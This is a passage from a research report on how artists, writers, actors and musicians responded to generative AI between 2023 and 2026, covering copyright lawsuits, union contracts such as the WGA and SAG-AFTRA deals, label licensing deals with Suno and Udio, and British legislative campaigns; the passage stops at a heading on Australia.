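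Freelancers can sometimes refuse more easily than employees, although employees may have a union. In this sample, 38% worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12% were union members. Most of the non-members had to refuse clients individually.

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, whom they found through Reddit and Twitter. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Dislike and refusal did not always go together. One artist who strongly disliked the tools occasionally used them, and another who felt neutral never had. Many refused out of loyalty to a community. Taylor and colleagues recall the anger in late 2023 when somebody used AI to complete Keith Haring's "Unfinished Painting". Haring, who died of AIDS, had left most of the canvas bare to show how the disease cut lives short.

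*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed 17 Chinese digital painters, 11 professionals and six hobbyists, from 2021 to 2025. It used a questionnaire and a long interview every year, and 13 of the painters took part every time. As a group, they moved from resistance to practical use and then to second thoughts, a change that a single survey or interview could not have shown.

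In 2021 one painter thought of the software as "a toy, not something that could threaten me". By 2022 AI pictures were all over Chinese art forums, and many of the painters were calling them garbage or collage. Over the next two years, the same people began using AI for limited tasks such as backgrounds, reference pictures and rough drafts for clients, often reluctantly, because colleagues were using it and deadlines were getting shorter. By 2025 some had settled on parts of the work that only a person should do, such as a face or the final pass. Others were exhausted or could not say what was left for them. By then a painter could see work they had called efficient in 2023 as exploitation.

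*Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same painters, describes this pattern as "recurring but non-uniform". Some painters never stopped refusing to use AI, and one person might let it do backgrounds while insisting that it could not be an author. Copyright remained a concern throughout. Seventeen people are too few to represent a profession, and China's game and web-fiction industries put unusual weight on speed. The early resistance was also to different software, because in 2021 "generative AI" mostly meant filters and avatar makers.

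Even so, these painters agreed to take part before good image generators existed, so the researchers did not select them for their anger about those tools. Their experience suggests that artists become less likely to personally refuse a tool once their competitors adopt it. Many of them changed how they worked without changing their minds about copyright, so they might still support a lawsuit or a new law.

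### What each side argues about fair use

Copyright owners had filed about 30 cases against AI companies by the end of 2024 and more than 70 by the end of 2025, according to the Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of the American cases by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows 139 by 31 August 2026. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) counts eight more that November.

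The main issue in most of the lawsuits is fair use. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, reduces the dispute to whether AI models help people create new expression or replace the works the models were trained on.

Developers say that training is "transformative", meaning that it uses a work for a new purpose, because the software analyses books and articles for patterns and does not offer them to anyone to read. They rely on a 2015 ruling that allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine. They also say that models rarely repeat their sources. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a New York court its own expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. That figure does not address the complaint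 that new text in the same style takes readers away.

Rights holders reply that a chatbot may make a book unnecessary, whereas a search engine sends people to it. In a brief against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) relies heavily on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, which were based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court held that licensing one of the portraits to a magazine served much the same purpose as licensing the photograph, so the portrait's new style did not excuse the licensing. The Alliance also argues that developers who knowingly used pirated copies have a weaker defence.

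The two sides disagree most sharply about lost licence fees. The Alliance says companies already sell licences for AI training, so a developer who takes works without one deprives their owners of income. Developers call this circular, because a fee is lost only if the law required one. Each licence that a record label or publisher signs slightly strengthens the rights holders' argument by showing that a market exists.

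### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use. He compared the software to a reader who learns from books and then writes something different. He gave little weight to the plaintiffs' complaint about competition from AI-generated books, which he likened to complaining that schools teach children to write. He also allowed Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

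But Anthropic had first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, even if the company later trained on some of the books. He then let the authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. About 482,000 books met the conditions for the class, including timely registration with the Copyright Office. A jury could therefore have awarded the class anything from about $360 million to about $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees, and to destroy the pirated files. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

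Anthropic paid the authors a very large sum for piracy, not for training. The settlement covers only the company's past conduct and does not license future use. It also did not change the rule that mattered most to the authors. Under Alsup's reasoning, another developer could still buy one second-hand copy of each book for a few dollars, scan it, train on it and owe the author nothing.

### Kadrey v. Meta

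Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court also ruled for the developer, in a suit against Meta by 13 authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman. His reasons were nearly the opposite of Alsup's. He thought training would be illegal in many circumstances because it dilutes the market for the original works. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because a child can't write millions of books.

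Meta won because the authors had mostly made other arguments and offered almost no evidence that AI-generated books were hurting their sales. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up the decision as finding that training is usually not fair use, but says the plaintiffs' poor lawyering saved Meta. The ruling binds only the 13 authors. Other issues were still due for trial, including whether Meta had shared pirated books with other people while downloading them.

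Chhabria had in effect told future plaintiffs what evidence to bring. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of Amazon novels is the kind of evidence the 13 authors lacked.

### The first appeal ruling

The first American appeal court to consider AI training and fair use ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, trained a legal search tool on material taken from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each case. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a decision that Ross had infringed copyright in the headnotes, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

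Mills reads the ruling as defeating fair use wherever a licensing market for training data exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too strong, because Ross used a rival's text to build a directly competing product, and its tool did not generate new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expected others to test the reasoning almost immediately.

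### Getty in London and GEMA in Munich

Two European courts have considered whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. A company can train in whichever country's law suits it best, but if the model is itself a copy, rights holders may be able to sue wherever the company supplies it.

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London for using its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. It dropped that claim during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an illegal copy brought into the country, but in November 2025 the High Court disagreed because the model's weights did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over early versions that had produced pictures with its watermark.

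A week later a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics. GEMA, the German royalty society that had sued Grundig over tape recorders in the 1950s, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The judges concluded that the model must contain the lyrics in some form, and that this counted as copying. They held that the text and data mining exception allowed a company to analyse works but not to keep them. They also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

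The courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. GEMA could point to specific lyrics that came out nearly intact, whereas Stable Diffusion rarely reproduces a particular photograph. The Munich reasoning would help the owners of famous songs and much-quoted texts, because models tend to memorise works that appear many times in their training data. An illustrator with a few hundred followers would find it harder to use. Both were first-instance rulings, so higher courts could still decide differently.

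### The illustrators' case and the OpenAI cases

Three illustrators, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed the first class action against companies behind AI image generators in January 2023. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of it that October, partly because McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their pictures with the Copyright Office. He let a revised version go ahead in 2024. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he has moved the main hearing to 29 September 2027, with no trial date. The copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway are still pending.

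The illustrators will therefore have waited more than four and a half years for that hearing, by which time the public will have been using image generators for five years. Registration may also limit what they can win, because an illustrator may have hundreds of pictures to register, while a novelist has one book every year or two and often a publisher's help. Other artists have struggled to get lawsuits under way. In August 2026 a judge dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta, though Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* notes that the artist could file a revised complaint.

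The OpenAI cases are much further along. In April 2025 American courts combined a dozen suits, including those by the Authors Guild and the New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Both sides have asked Stein to decide on fair use without a trial, but he had not ruled as of 11 November 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The news publishers say the case involves 10.8 million works. If the court counted each one separately, the usual minimum damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

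Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The actors' and screenwriters' unions supported the plaintiffs, along with publishers and record companies. Librarians, technology investors and some authors and musicians supported OpenAI. The foundation that runs Wikipedia took neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation thought training was probably fair use, but that a chatbot probably infringes copyright when it fetches web pages and repeats them in its answers.

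The US government backed OpenAI. On 1 September the Justice Department told Stein that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). It also argued that forcing American companies to pay for licences would put them at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Lord Liverpool gave a similar reason for refusing to regulate the stocking trade in 1812. A Times spokesman responded to the brief by saying that the administration was siding with trillion-dollar companies against the people whose work they had stolen. The government's opinion does not bind a judge, but it deprives the plaintiffs of an ally that earlier movements often needed.

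Judges may also be dissatisfied with the developers' answers. Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

### The labels' deals with Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio are programs that turn a written request into a finished song. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued their makers. Suno admitted in its defence that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings from the open internet, and argued that this was fair use.

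Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio in November and then with Suno. According to a map of the cases at the end of August 2026, two labels, Universal and Sony, were still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing Udio.

The settlements came with licences that changed what the programs could do. Udio stopped letting users download their songs, which angered many subscribers, and planned a new service that would keep the music on its own site. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones and to limit downloads, mainly to paying customers. The labels thus got payment and some restrictions on the technology before any court had ruled on whether the training was legal.

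They could do this because, unlike a freelance illustrator, each owned a huge catalogue of valuable recordings and could afford years of litigation. Suno and Udio were also young companies that faced damages of up to $150,000 per recording.

### Who gets the money

The companies did not publish the financial terms. Warner announced that its artists and songwriters could choose whether to let Suno's users use their names, voices and likenesses. However, the label usually owns the recordings used for training.

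*Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) reports that artists' and managers' groups protested over AI deals in June 2026. They complained about letters that signed existing artists up unless they opted out, and said new artists could get a contract only by accepting broad AI clauses. They want labels to stop treating AI income as their own general revenue, and to state what percentage goes to the artist, the label and the AI company. Musicians have also gone to court over the deals, relying on their union contract.

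Under the Anthropic settlement, the default for most books from general publishers is an equal split between author and publisher, as songwriters and music publishers once split the two cents from each piano roll. An author whose book qualified might receive about $1,500, minus legal costs. Self-published authors who owned all their rights could keep the whole payment. The settlement covered books, so it left out most illustrators and musicians.

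### More music than anyone plays

The supply of AI music has kept growing despite the lawsuits and licences. Deezer, a French streaming service that uses software to detect AI music, received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025. In October 2026, Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the figure was nearly 90,000 and that these tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days. Part of the increase may reflect better detection.

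Listeners have not taken up AI music at nearly the same rate. AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams. In 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, usually because somebody had programmed computers to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, AI tracks make up less than half a per cent of what people choose to play on Deezer.

This may be partly because Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Without labels, few listeners could avoid them by ear. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which Deezer commissioned, 97% failed a test of picking out the AI songs. Deezer therefore does roughly what the supermarkets did for shoppers who did not want modified soya. It loses little by doing so, because it earns nothing from fake streams and has plenty of other music to offer.

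A novelist suing over AI training can show a judge the sales that AI-heavy books have already made on Amazon. A musician who relied on Deezer's numbers could show that many AI tracks had been uploaded, but not that they had drawn away many listeners.

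## Strikes and contracts over AI in film, television and music, 2023 to 2026

A union can bargain over AI without first proving in court that AI has reduced anyone's sales. Screenwriters and actors bargained over it in 2023, when most lawsuits over AI training had barely begun. They also had leverage that illustrators lacked, because studios could not make new films and series without them.

### The writers' strike of 2023

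In its 2023 talks with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the main studios and streaming services, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) made proposals on pay, staffing and streaming residuals, and a shorter one on AI. The AI proposal, quoted in an article from Loyola Marymount University, would have banned using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using its output as source material, and training AI on work written under the contract. The studios rejected it and offered annual meetings about technology. The writers went on strike on 2 May.

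By August the studios had conceded part of the proposal. 404 Media's *Disney and Netflix Concede AI Is Not a Person or a Writer* reports that they accepted that AI was not a writer under the contract and offered to tell writers when material came from AI. They refused to concede on training, according to Audacy's *WGA says latest studio offer still falls short of demands*. The strike ended on 27 September after 148 days, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over*.

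The rule on source material affects writers' pay. A writer who rewrites someone else's script earns less than one who writes the first draft, and may get a smaller share of the credit, on which residuals depend. Without the rule, a studio could have used AI to generate a poor script and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. According to WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026), that writer now counts as the first writer. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't make them use it.

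The contract's staffing rules do not mention AI, but they may protect as many jobs as its AI rules, because a studio must hire a minimum number of writers whatever software it gives them. According to the WGA's summary, a series of 7 to 12 episodes needs at least five writers once a company has ordered it, and a longer one needs six, unless one writer writes every episode.

The agreement did not settle whether writers' work could be used to train AI. The Writers Guild kept the right to argue that such training broke the contract or the law. Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* describes both sides as reserving their rights because the law was uncertain. Writers gained nothing immediately from this right, and they have limited means of using it because the studios usually own the copyright in scripts. Unlike a novelist, who can sue a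 company that trained on her book, a screenwriter usually has to hope that the studio will sue. In December 2024 the Guild wrote to the heads of seven companies urging them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work.

### The actors and their replicas

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck on 14 July 2023 and returned to work on 9 November, after 118 days. It was worried about digital replicas, which copy a particular actor's voice or appearance, and synthetic performers, which are invented people who resemble no particular actor.

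At the start of the strike, SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The studios denied it. The contract required consent and payment for replicas, including those of dead actors, according to the union's list of gains. Producers also needed an actor's consent to prompt an AI system with the actor's name and features to create a synthetic performer with, for example, recognisably the same eyes or nose.

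Consent works well for replicas because a real actor can refuse. A synthetic performer that resembles nobody has no such actor, so the union could get only notice and a chance to bargain. Some members thought this too weak and campaigned against the deal, which passed with 78% of the vote on a turnout of 38%.

### The video game strike

SAG-AFTRA also represents video game voice actors and motion-capture performers. Motion-capture performers wear suits covered in markers, and software transfers their movements to characters such as soldiers, dragons or robots. Both groups' contract with several large companies, including Activision and Electronic Arts, expired in 2022, and they went on strike on 26 July 2024.

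The two sides had agreed on much of the pay but disagreed over AI, particularly where it affected movement performers. The union said that the companies' offer would treat some recorded movement only as data, so a studio could train software on a stunt performer's falls and owe the performer nothing for new falls the software generates. A rule that protects only recognisable people does little for performers who play creatures such as dragons, because viewers can't recognise them.

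The strike lasted about ten and a half months. Games take years to make, so a stoppage by performers hurts the companies slowly, and many titles already in production were exempt. The union also signed separate agreements covering more than 100 games with companies that accepted its AI terms. These agreements probably put less pressure on rivals than Decca's early deal did during the recording ban of the 1940s, because the largest publishers did not need to match a small studio's game.

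Members approved a new contract in July 2025 with 95% in favour. It requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. It also immediately raised pay by about 15%.

Consent can protect one performer at the expense of another. In May 2025, during the strike, the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed. The union still filed a complaint with the federal labour board, because other actors had made a living imitating that voice in games and the company had not bargained with the union over replacing them.

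### The writers settle early

Writers and film and television actors both reached new contracts in 2026 without a strike. The writers made their deal more than a month before the old contract expired and ratified it on 24 April. It runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, four years instead of the usual three.

Most of the negotiation was about health insurance. The studios were making fewer programmes, so fewer writers were paying into the Guild's health fund while medical costs rose steeply. The WGA says the companies will add $280 million in new money over the term of the contract. In exchange, the writers accepted a first-year increase of 1.5% in most minimum rates, compared with 5% in 2023.

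The contract keeps all the 2023 AI rules and adds one. A company that licenses scripts, or the programmes made from them, to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) judged that this made licensing only slightly more onerous, and suggested the industry was still worn out from 2023. Fewer jobs also make a strike harder to sustain, because more strikers have no savings and there is less work to go back to.

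The extra year delays the writers' next chance to threaten a strike until 2030, because American unions generally give up the right to strike while a contract is in force. AI may change a lot by then, since ChatGPT was released less than four years before the writers ratified the deal.

### What the actors won on synthetic performers

The actors' talks began on 9 February 2026 and ended on 2 May, with a six-week break while the studios negotiated with the writers, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The actors also accepted a four-year term, to 30 June 2030. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the studios proposed the extra year for stability and the union agreed only after they made it worthwhile.

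Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose makers had tried to interest talent agents in 2025, had already alarmed many actors. Observers expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", under which any production using such a character would pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused because they had no plans to use synthetic performers and disliked writing rules for something hypothetical. Collingridge's argument about controlling technology suggests that a rule is easiest to get at this stage, while the technology's use is still hypothetical.

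The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the terms the union accepted instead. A "Synthetic" is a digital character made with generative AI that plays a role for which the producer has hired no human. The term covers only characters that give the clear impression of being a real person, resemble no identifiable performer and have no human voice. Producers accept "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to put a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must also follow a strict schedule for notifying the union and bargaining.

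A producer might want to use a Synthetic for a dangerous fall, arguing that no actor could do it safely. The union can reply that a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid, could perform the same fall. The producer therefore has to show what the Synthetic adds over both a human and a replica. If the union thinks the producer has broken these commitments, it can go to arbitration, and the damages can exceed what an actor would have earned.

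The rule has three weak points. A statement that producers "do not intend" to do something is weaker than a promise not to do it. TheWrap's sources say the contract does not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator will have to decide what it means. The definition also covers only characters without a human voice, so a producer who hires a voice actor for an AI-generated body may fall outside the rule altogether.

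Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that uncertainty would itself deter producers. He expected each case to take about a month, a serious delay for a production with stages booked and a cast waiting. That could plausibly deter a producer from using a synthetic performer for a single role in an expensive film. But a studio that used synthetic performers routinely could build the month into its schedule, whereas the Tilly Tax would have removed the wage savings every time.

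### Better terms for replicas

The contract's other AI terms mostly close gaps that the 2023 rules had left:

| Use of a digital replica | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Unclear | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Replica the producer did not make, such as an actor's own | Consent, but pay open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a human would get them |
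| Dubbing a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Use during a strike | No specific bar | Barred where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |

The strike rule protects the union's main source of power. Theatre owners in the 1920s could play recorded music when their orchestras walked out, and without the rule a studio might have used scans of its cast in a similar way. But the rule covers only replicas, and a studio facing a strike in 2030 may also have good synthetic performers.

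Members approved the deal on 4 June. Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, reports 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted yes, compared with about 30% in 2023, when the margin was narrower. Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, says a walkout never seemed likely. Many members may have been content, and others get so little film work that the terms hardly affect them. Either way, the vote is poor evidence of enthusiasm for the AI rules, because members voted on them together with a pension merger and annual raises of 3%.

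### Notice of training licences, but no payment

Actors got almost the same rule on training as the writers did. If a producer licenses performances to train AI, it must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

The actors' version applies only when the producer is paid, the licensee is an unaffiliated company, and the system is commercially available to the public. A studio would not have to tell the union if it trained its own private tool on its film library or gave the films to a sister company. Either seems at least as likely to affect actors' jobs as licensing the films to an outside developer, because a studio would presumably train such a tool to make films.

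Studios have owed actors residuals for films sold to television since 1960, but if a studio sells the same film as training data, the 2026 contract requires it only to send a notice and attend a meeting. The unions at least learn that a licence exists, while musicians are still trying to find out whether their work has been licensed. The unions are also still contesting the issue in court, through a joint brief against OpenAI with the musicians' and directors' unions.

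### Animation and Netflix

Voice actors in television animation never appear on screen, so an AI voice alone could replace them. An earlier contract required studios to meet regularly with the union about AI, including ways to track the use of replicas, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025). On 29 October 2026 members ratified successor contracts for television and basic cable, with about 94.5% in favour. Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, reports stronger AI protections and pay increases of 12.6% over the term. Both new contracts, like the main contract, run to 30 June 2030.

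The latest deal is between SAG-AFTRA and Netflix, which has had its own contract with the union since 2019. Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*, reported a tentative agreement on 17 November 2026.

### The musicians' "new use" clause

The musicians' union got AI terms from the film studios fairly easily. In 2024, a few months after the actors' strike, the AFM agreed to a contract for film and television musicians with limits on AI and pay for its use. The talks took 12 days, according to AMPTP's *The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) Ratifies Contract*. The union has had much more difficulty with the record labels, which, unlike the studios, have already licensed recordings to AI companies.

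The union's contract with the labels, the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, expired on 31 January 2026. The parties extended its pay rates to 31 July, according to the Toronto Musicians' Association's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement*. Elsila reports that talks on a new contract began in March with a rally in Times Square, where musicians from the New York branch played. On 5 June the union sued Universal and Warner over their deals with the AI music companies Suno and Udio.

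The suit relies on Article 21 of the labour agreement rather than on copyright, which the musicians do not own. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) quotes the article. If a label uses a record made since January 1954 for a purpose the agreement does not cover, it must pay the musicians what they would have earned had they originally recorded it for that purpose. The union traces such clauses to the 1940s, the decade of Petrillo's recording bans.

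When a label licenses an old record for a film soundtrack, the musicians who played on it should get roughly what the union's film contract would have paid them to record the music for the film. For some other uses, such as video games, the agreement gives musicians a percentage of the label's licence income.

The union says that training an AI model is also a new use, and that thousands of the licensed recordings fall under the agreement. It complains that the labels have not said which recordings they licensed, although the agreement requires a label to report the recording, its artists, date and intended use, and who has received it. The union also quotes the labels' own 2024 lawsuits, in which they accused Suno and Udio of "replacing the work of human artists".

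Universal's answer is quite strong. In a letter to the court, it called Article 21 "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. On Universal's reading, the clause determines which existing rate a label must use, so it applies only where another union contract already sets one. Film music has such a rate, but the union's complaint doesn't include one for music recorded to train AI, and it leaves the damages to be decided at trial.

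The wording favours Universal on how to calculate a payment, but it would be odd if musicians were paid for every new use except those that don't yet have a price. The demand for information looks stronger, since the reporting form covers any sale, lease or other permission to use a recording. Even a partial victory that revealed which recordings the labels had licensed would help the union decide what to ask for.

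After Warner objected that the union had sued the wrong company, the amended complaint of 24 July named two Warner labels instead of the parent. Judge Edgardo Ramos allowed both companies to ask him to dismiss the case, with written arguments due to finish on 11 September. Warner also accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". It has a point about the timing, because the musicians would start the talks with a right to payment if the old contract already covers AI. Otherwise they would have to bargain for that right.

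### The campaign and the talks with the labels

In October the union launched its "Human Made, Human Paid" campaign, two weeks before the talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume on 3 November, according to The Trichordist. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement by early December 2026.

Singers are better off than instrumentalists for now, because the contract SAG-AFTRA negotiated with the labels in 2024 makes labels pay for purely synthetic voices. If a label licenses such a track for another medium, it must also notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over pay. The contract does not cover synthetic guitars, because instrumentalists belong to a different union, the American Federation of Musicians. The singers' contract is due to run until at least 31 December 2026, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3%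 Compounded Wage Increase*, so both unions could soon be bargaining with the same labels. In 1942 the companies got round Petrillo's ban by recording singers without bands, and a joint campaign would make that harder to repeat.

A strike would still be less effective than it was in 1942, because the labels could keep licensing old records to AI companies and use AI to produce backing tracks during a stoppage. The union's lawsuit matters partly because it concerns recordings that a strike would not stop the labels from licensing.

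### Who is outside the contracts

These contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so a small firm without a union contract that makes a film entirely with AI has no obligations to SAG-AFTRA. The union can put some pressure on firms without a contract because it forbids its members to work for them, including through replicas, but a producer with a wholly synthetic cast doesn't need any members.

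New formats can also fall partly outside the union's contracts. Companies have begun making "verticals", very short dramas for phone screens. If an AMPTP studio makes one now, pay is negotiable and many of the usual terms do not apply. The 2026 contract lets the union ask for talks if the studios move beyond experiments. If the talks fail, the union may publish advice to actors on what to ask for individually.

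Freelancers who record for independent labels have no such contract. In a petition on their behalf, Ray blames the AFM for failing to organise labels that release music through services such as DistroKid and TuneCore. The AFM is about a third of its 1947 size, so a good contract for its members would cover far fewer working musicians than Petrillo's did.

Other film workers have unions but weaker terms on AI. Members of the Animation Guild, who draw and design American animation, approved a contract in December 2024 that provides for notice and consultation about AI. Unlike the writers, the artists have no right to refuse to use it, so a studio can require a storyboard artist to work with an image generator.

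Newcomers may lose most from the writers' 2026 deal, for reasons that have little to do with AI. A writer currently has to earn $46,759 a year to qualify for the Guild's health insurance. The threshold rises to $53,773 in July 2027, about 10% higher than under the old formula. A writer who earns $50,000 that year will not qualify, though she would have previously.

Writers between jobs can also use points from earlier years to stay insured, but this too will become harder for people on modest pay. At present, anyone who qualifies for cover gets one point a year and can start using points after collecting ten, which is enough for a year of the main plan. From 2027, a writer will have to earn $200,000 to get a point, and a year of that plan will take 16. The Guild's reasons for these changes were that the fund was running short and the points brought in no money. But a young writer whose job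 AI does not take may still find it harder to stay in the profession, and the staffing rules help only those who get into a writers' room.

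## Campaigns for new law in Britain, Australia, the United States and the European Union, 2023 to 2026

Creators have also asked legislatures for rules that would cover every AI company, including those without a union contract. In Britain and Australia, they have mostly defended copyright against plans to let AI companies train without permission. In the United States and the European Union, they have won some narrow protections, but none of the four jurisdictions has made developers pay for the work they train on.

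### Britain's opt-out plan

In 2022 British ministers proposed a text and data mining exception that would have covered commercial AI and given owners no opt-out. They withdrew it early in 2023 after musicians and publishers objected. That August a committee of MPs still criticized the idea because it would have reduced art to mere "inputs" for AI systems, according to GigaLaw's *UK Lawmakers Want Government to Enforce Clearer, Tougher Rules for AI*.

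A new government proposed a milder version in December 2024. Developers could copy any work they had lawful access to unless its owner opted out, and they would have to disclose some information about their training data. Ministers also consulted on leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in every case, and allowing all training. They preferred the opt-out, hoping it would keep AI companies in Britain while letting owners refuse.

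An opt-out is hard to use. An illustrator can put a notice on her website, but she can't add one to the copies of her picture that bookshops, magazines and fans have posted elsewhere. Ministers accepted that the tools for opting out were not yet good enough.

### The silent album and "Make It Fair"

On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, newspapers across the country, including most of the national dailies, printed the same "Make It Fair" cover. More than 1,000 musicians, among them Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios. They used its track titles, read in order, to accuse the government of legalising music theft to benefit AI companies. The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who organised the album, had resigned from Stability AI in 2023 over its use of copyrighted work.

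The government received more than 11,500 responses. Of those who answered through its online form, 88% wanted licences in every case and 3% backed the opt-out. Campaign groups had urged their supporters to respond, so these figures show how well creators had organised but are weak evidence of general public opinion.

### Baroness Kidron's amendments

Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, proposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about matters such as digital identity and customer data. Her amendments would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. She did not change the rules on payment, because owners who knew about the copying could enforce the rights they already had.

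On 12 May 2025 the Lords passed one version by 272 votes to 125. The government used its large majority in the Commons to remove it, and the Lords kept proposing new versions until June, when they gave way, as the unelected chamber eventually does by convention. The Act became law on 19 June without a duty of disclosure, but it required the government to publish a report and an economic impact assessment within nine months.

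This gave the campaign a deadline. On 6 March 2026, twelve days before the report was due, a Lords committee urged the government to rule out the opt-out plan and publish a final decision within a year, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026). *Lords demand respect for copyright*, published by the London Freelance Branch of a journalists' union, quotes the committee's warning that Britain might drift into "tacit acceptance" of unlicensed use.

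SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) describes the creative industries' rejection of the opt-out plan as overwhelming. In its report of 18 March, the government no longer preferred that plan but chose no replacement. TechRound quotes the government as agreeing that "greater transparency" about training data would help owners assert their rights. The government proposed to work with the industry on best practice, which might later inform legislation, and admitted that existing law did not cover every misuse of a voice or face. The latest step was its reply to the Lords committee, which the committee had published by 22 May 2026.

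British creators therefore saved the existing law but won no new right. That law also has a large gap, because under the High Court's ruling in the Getty case a company can train a model abroad and supply it in Britain.

It is hard to say who changed the government's position. Newspaper owners, who had articles to license, gave the campaign front-page coverage that illustrators could not have bought. Famous musicians drew attention, and Kidron's amendments forced ministers to explain themselves in public for months. Large copyright owners may benefit most. Serena Dederding, of the Copyright Licensing Agency, told the committee that direct deals tended to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

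### Australia refuses an exception

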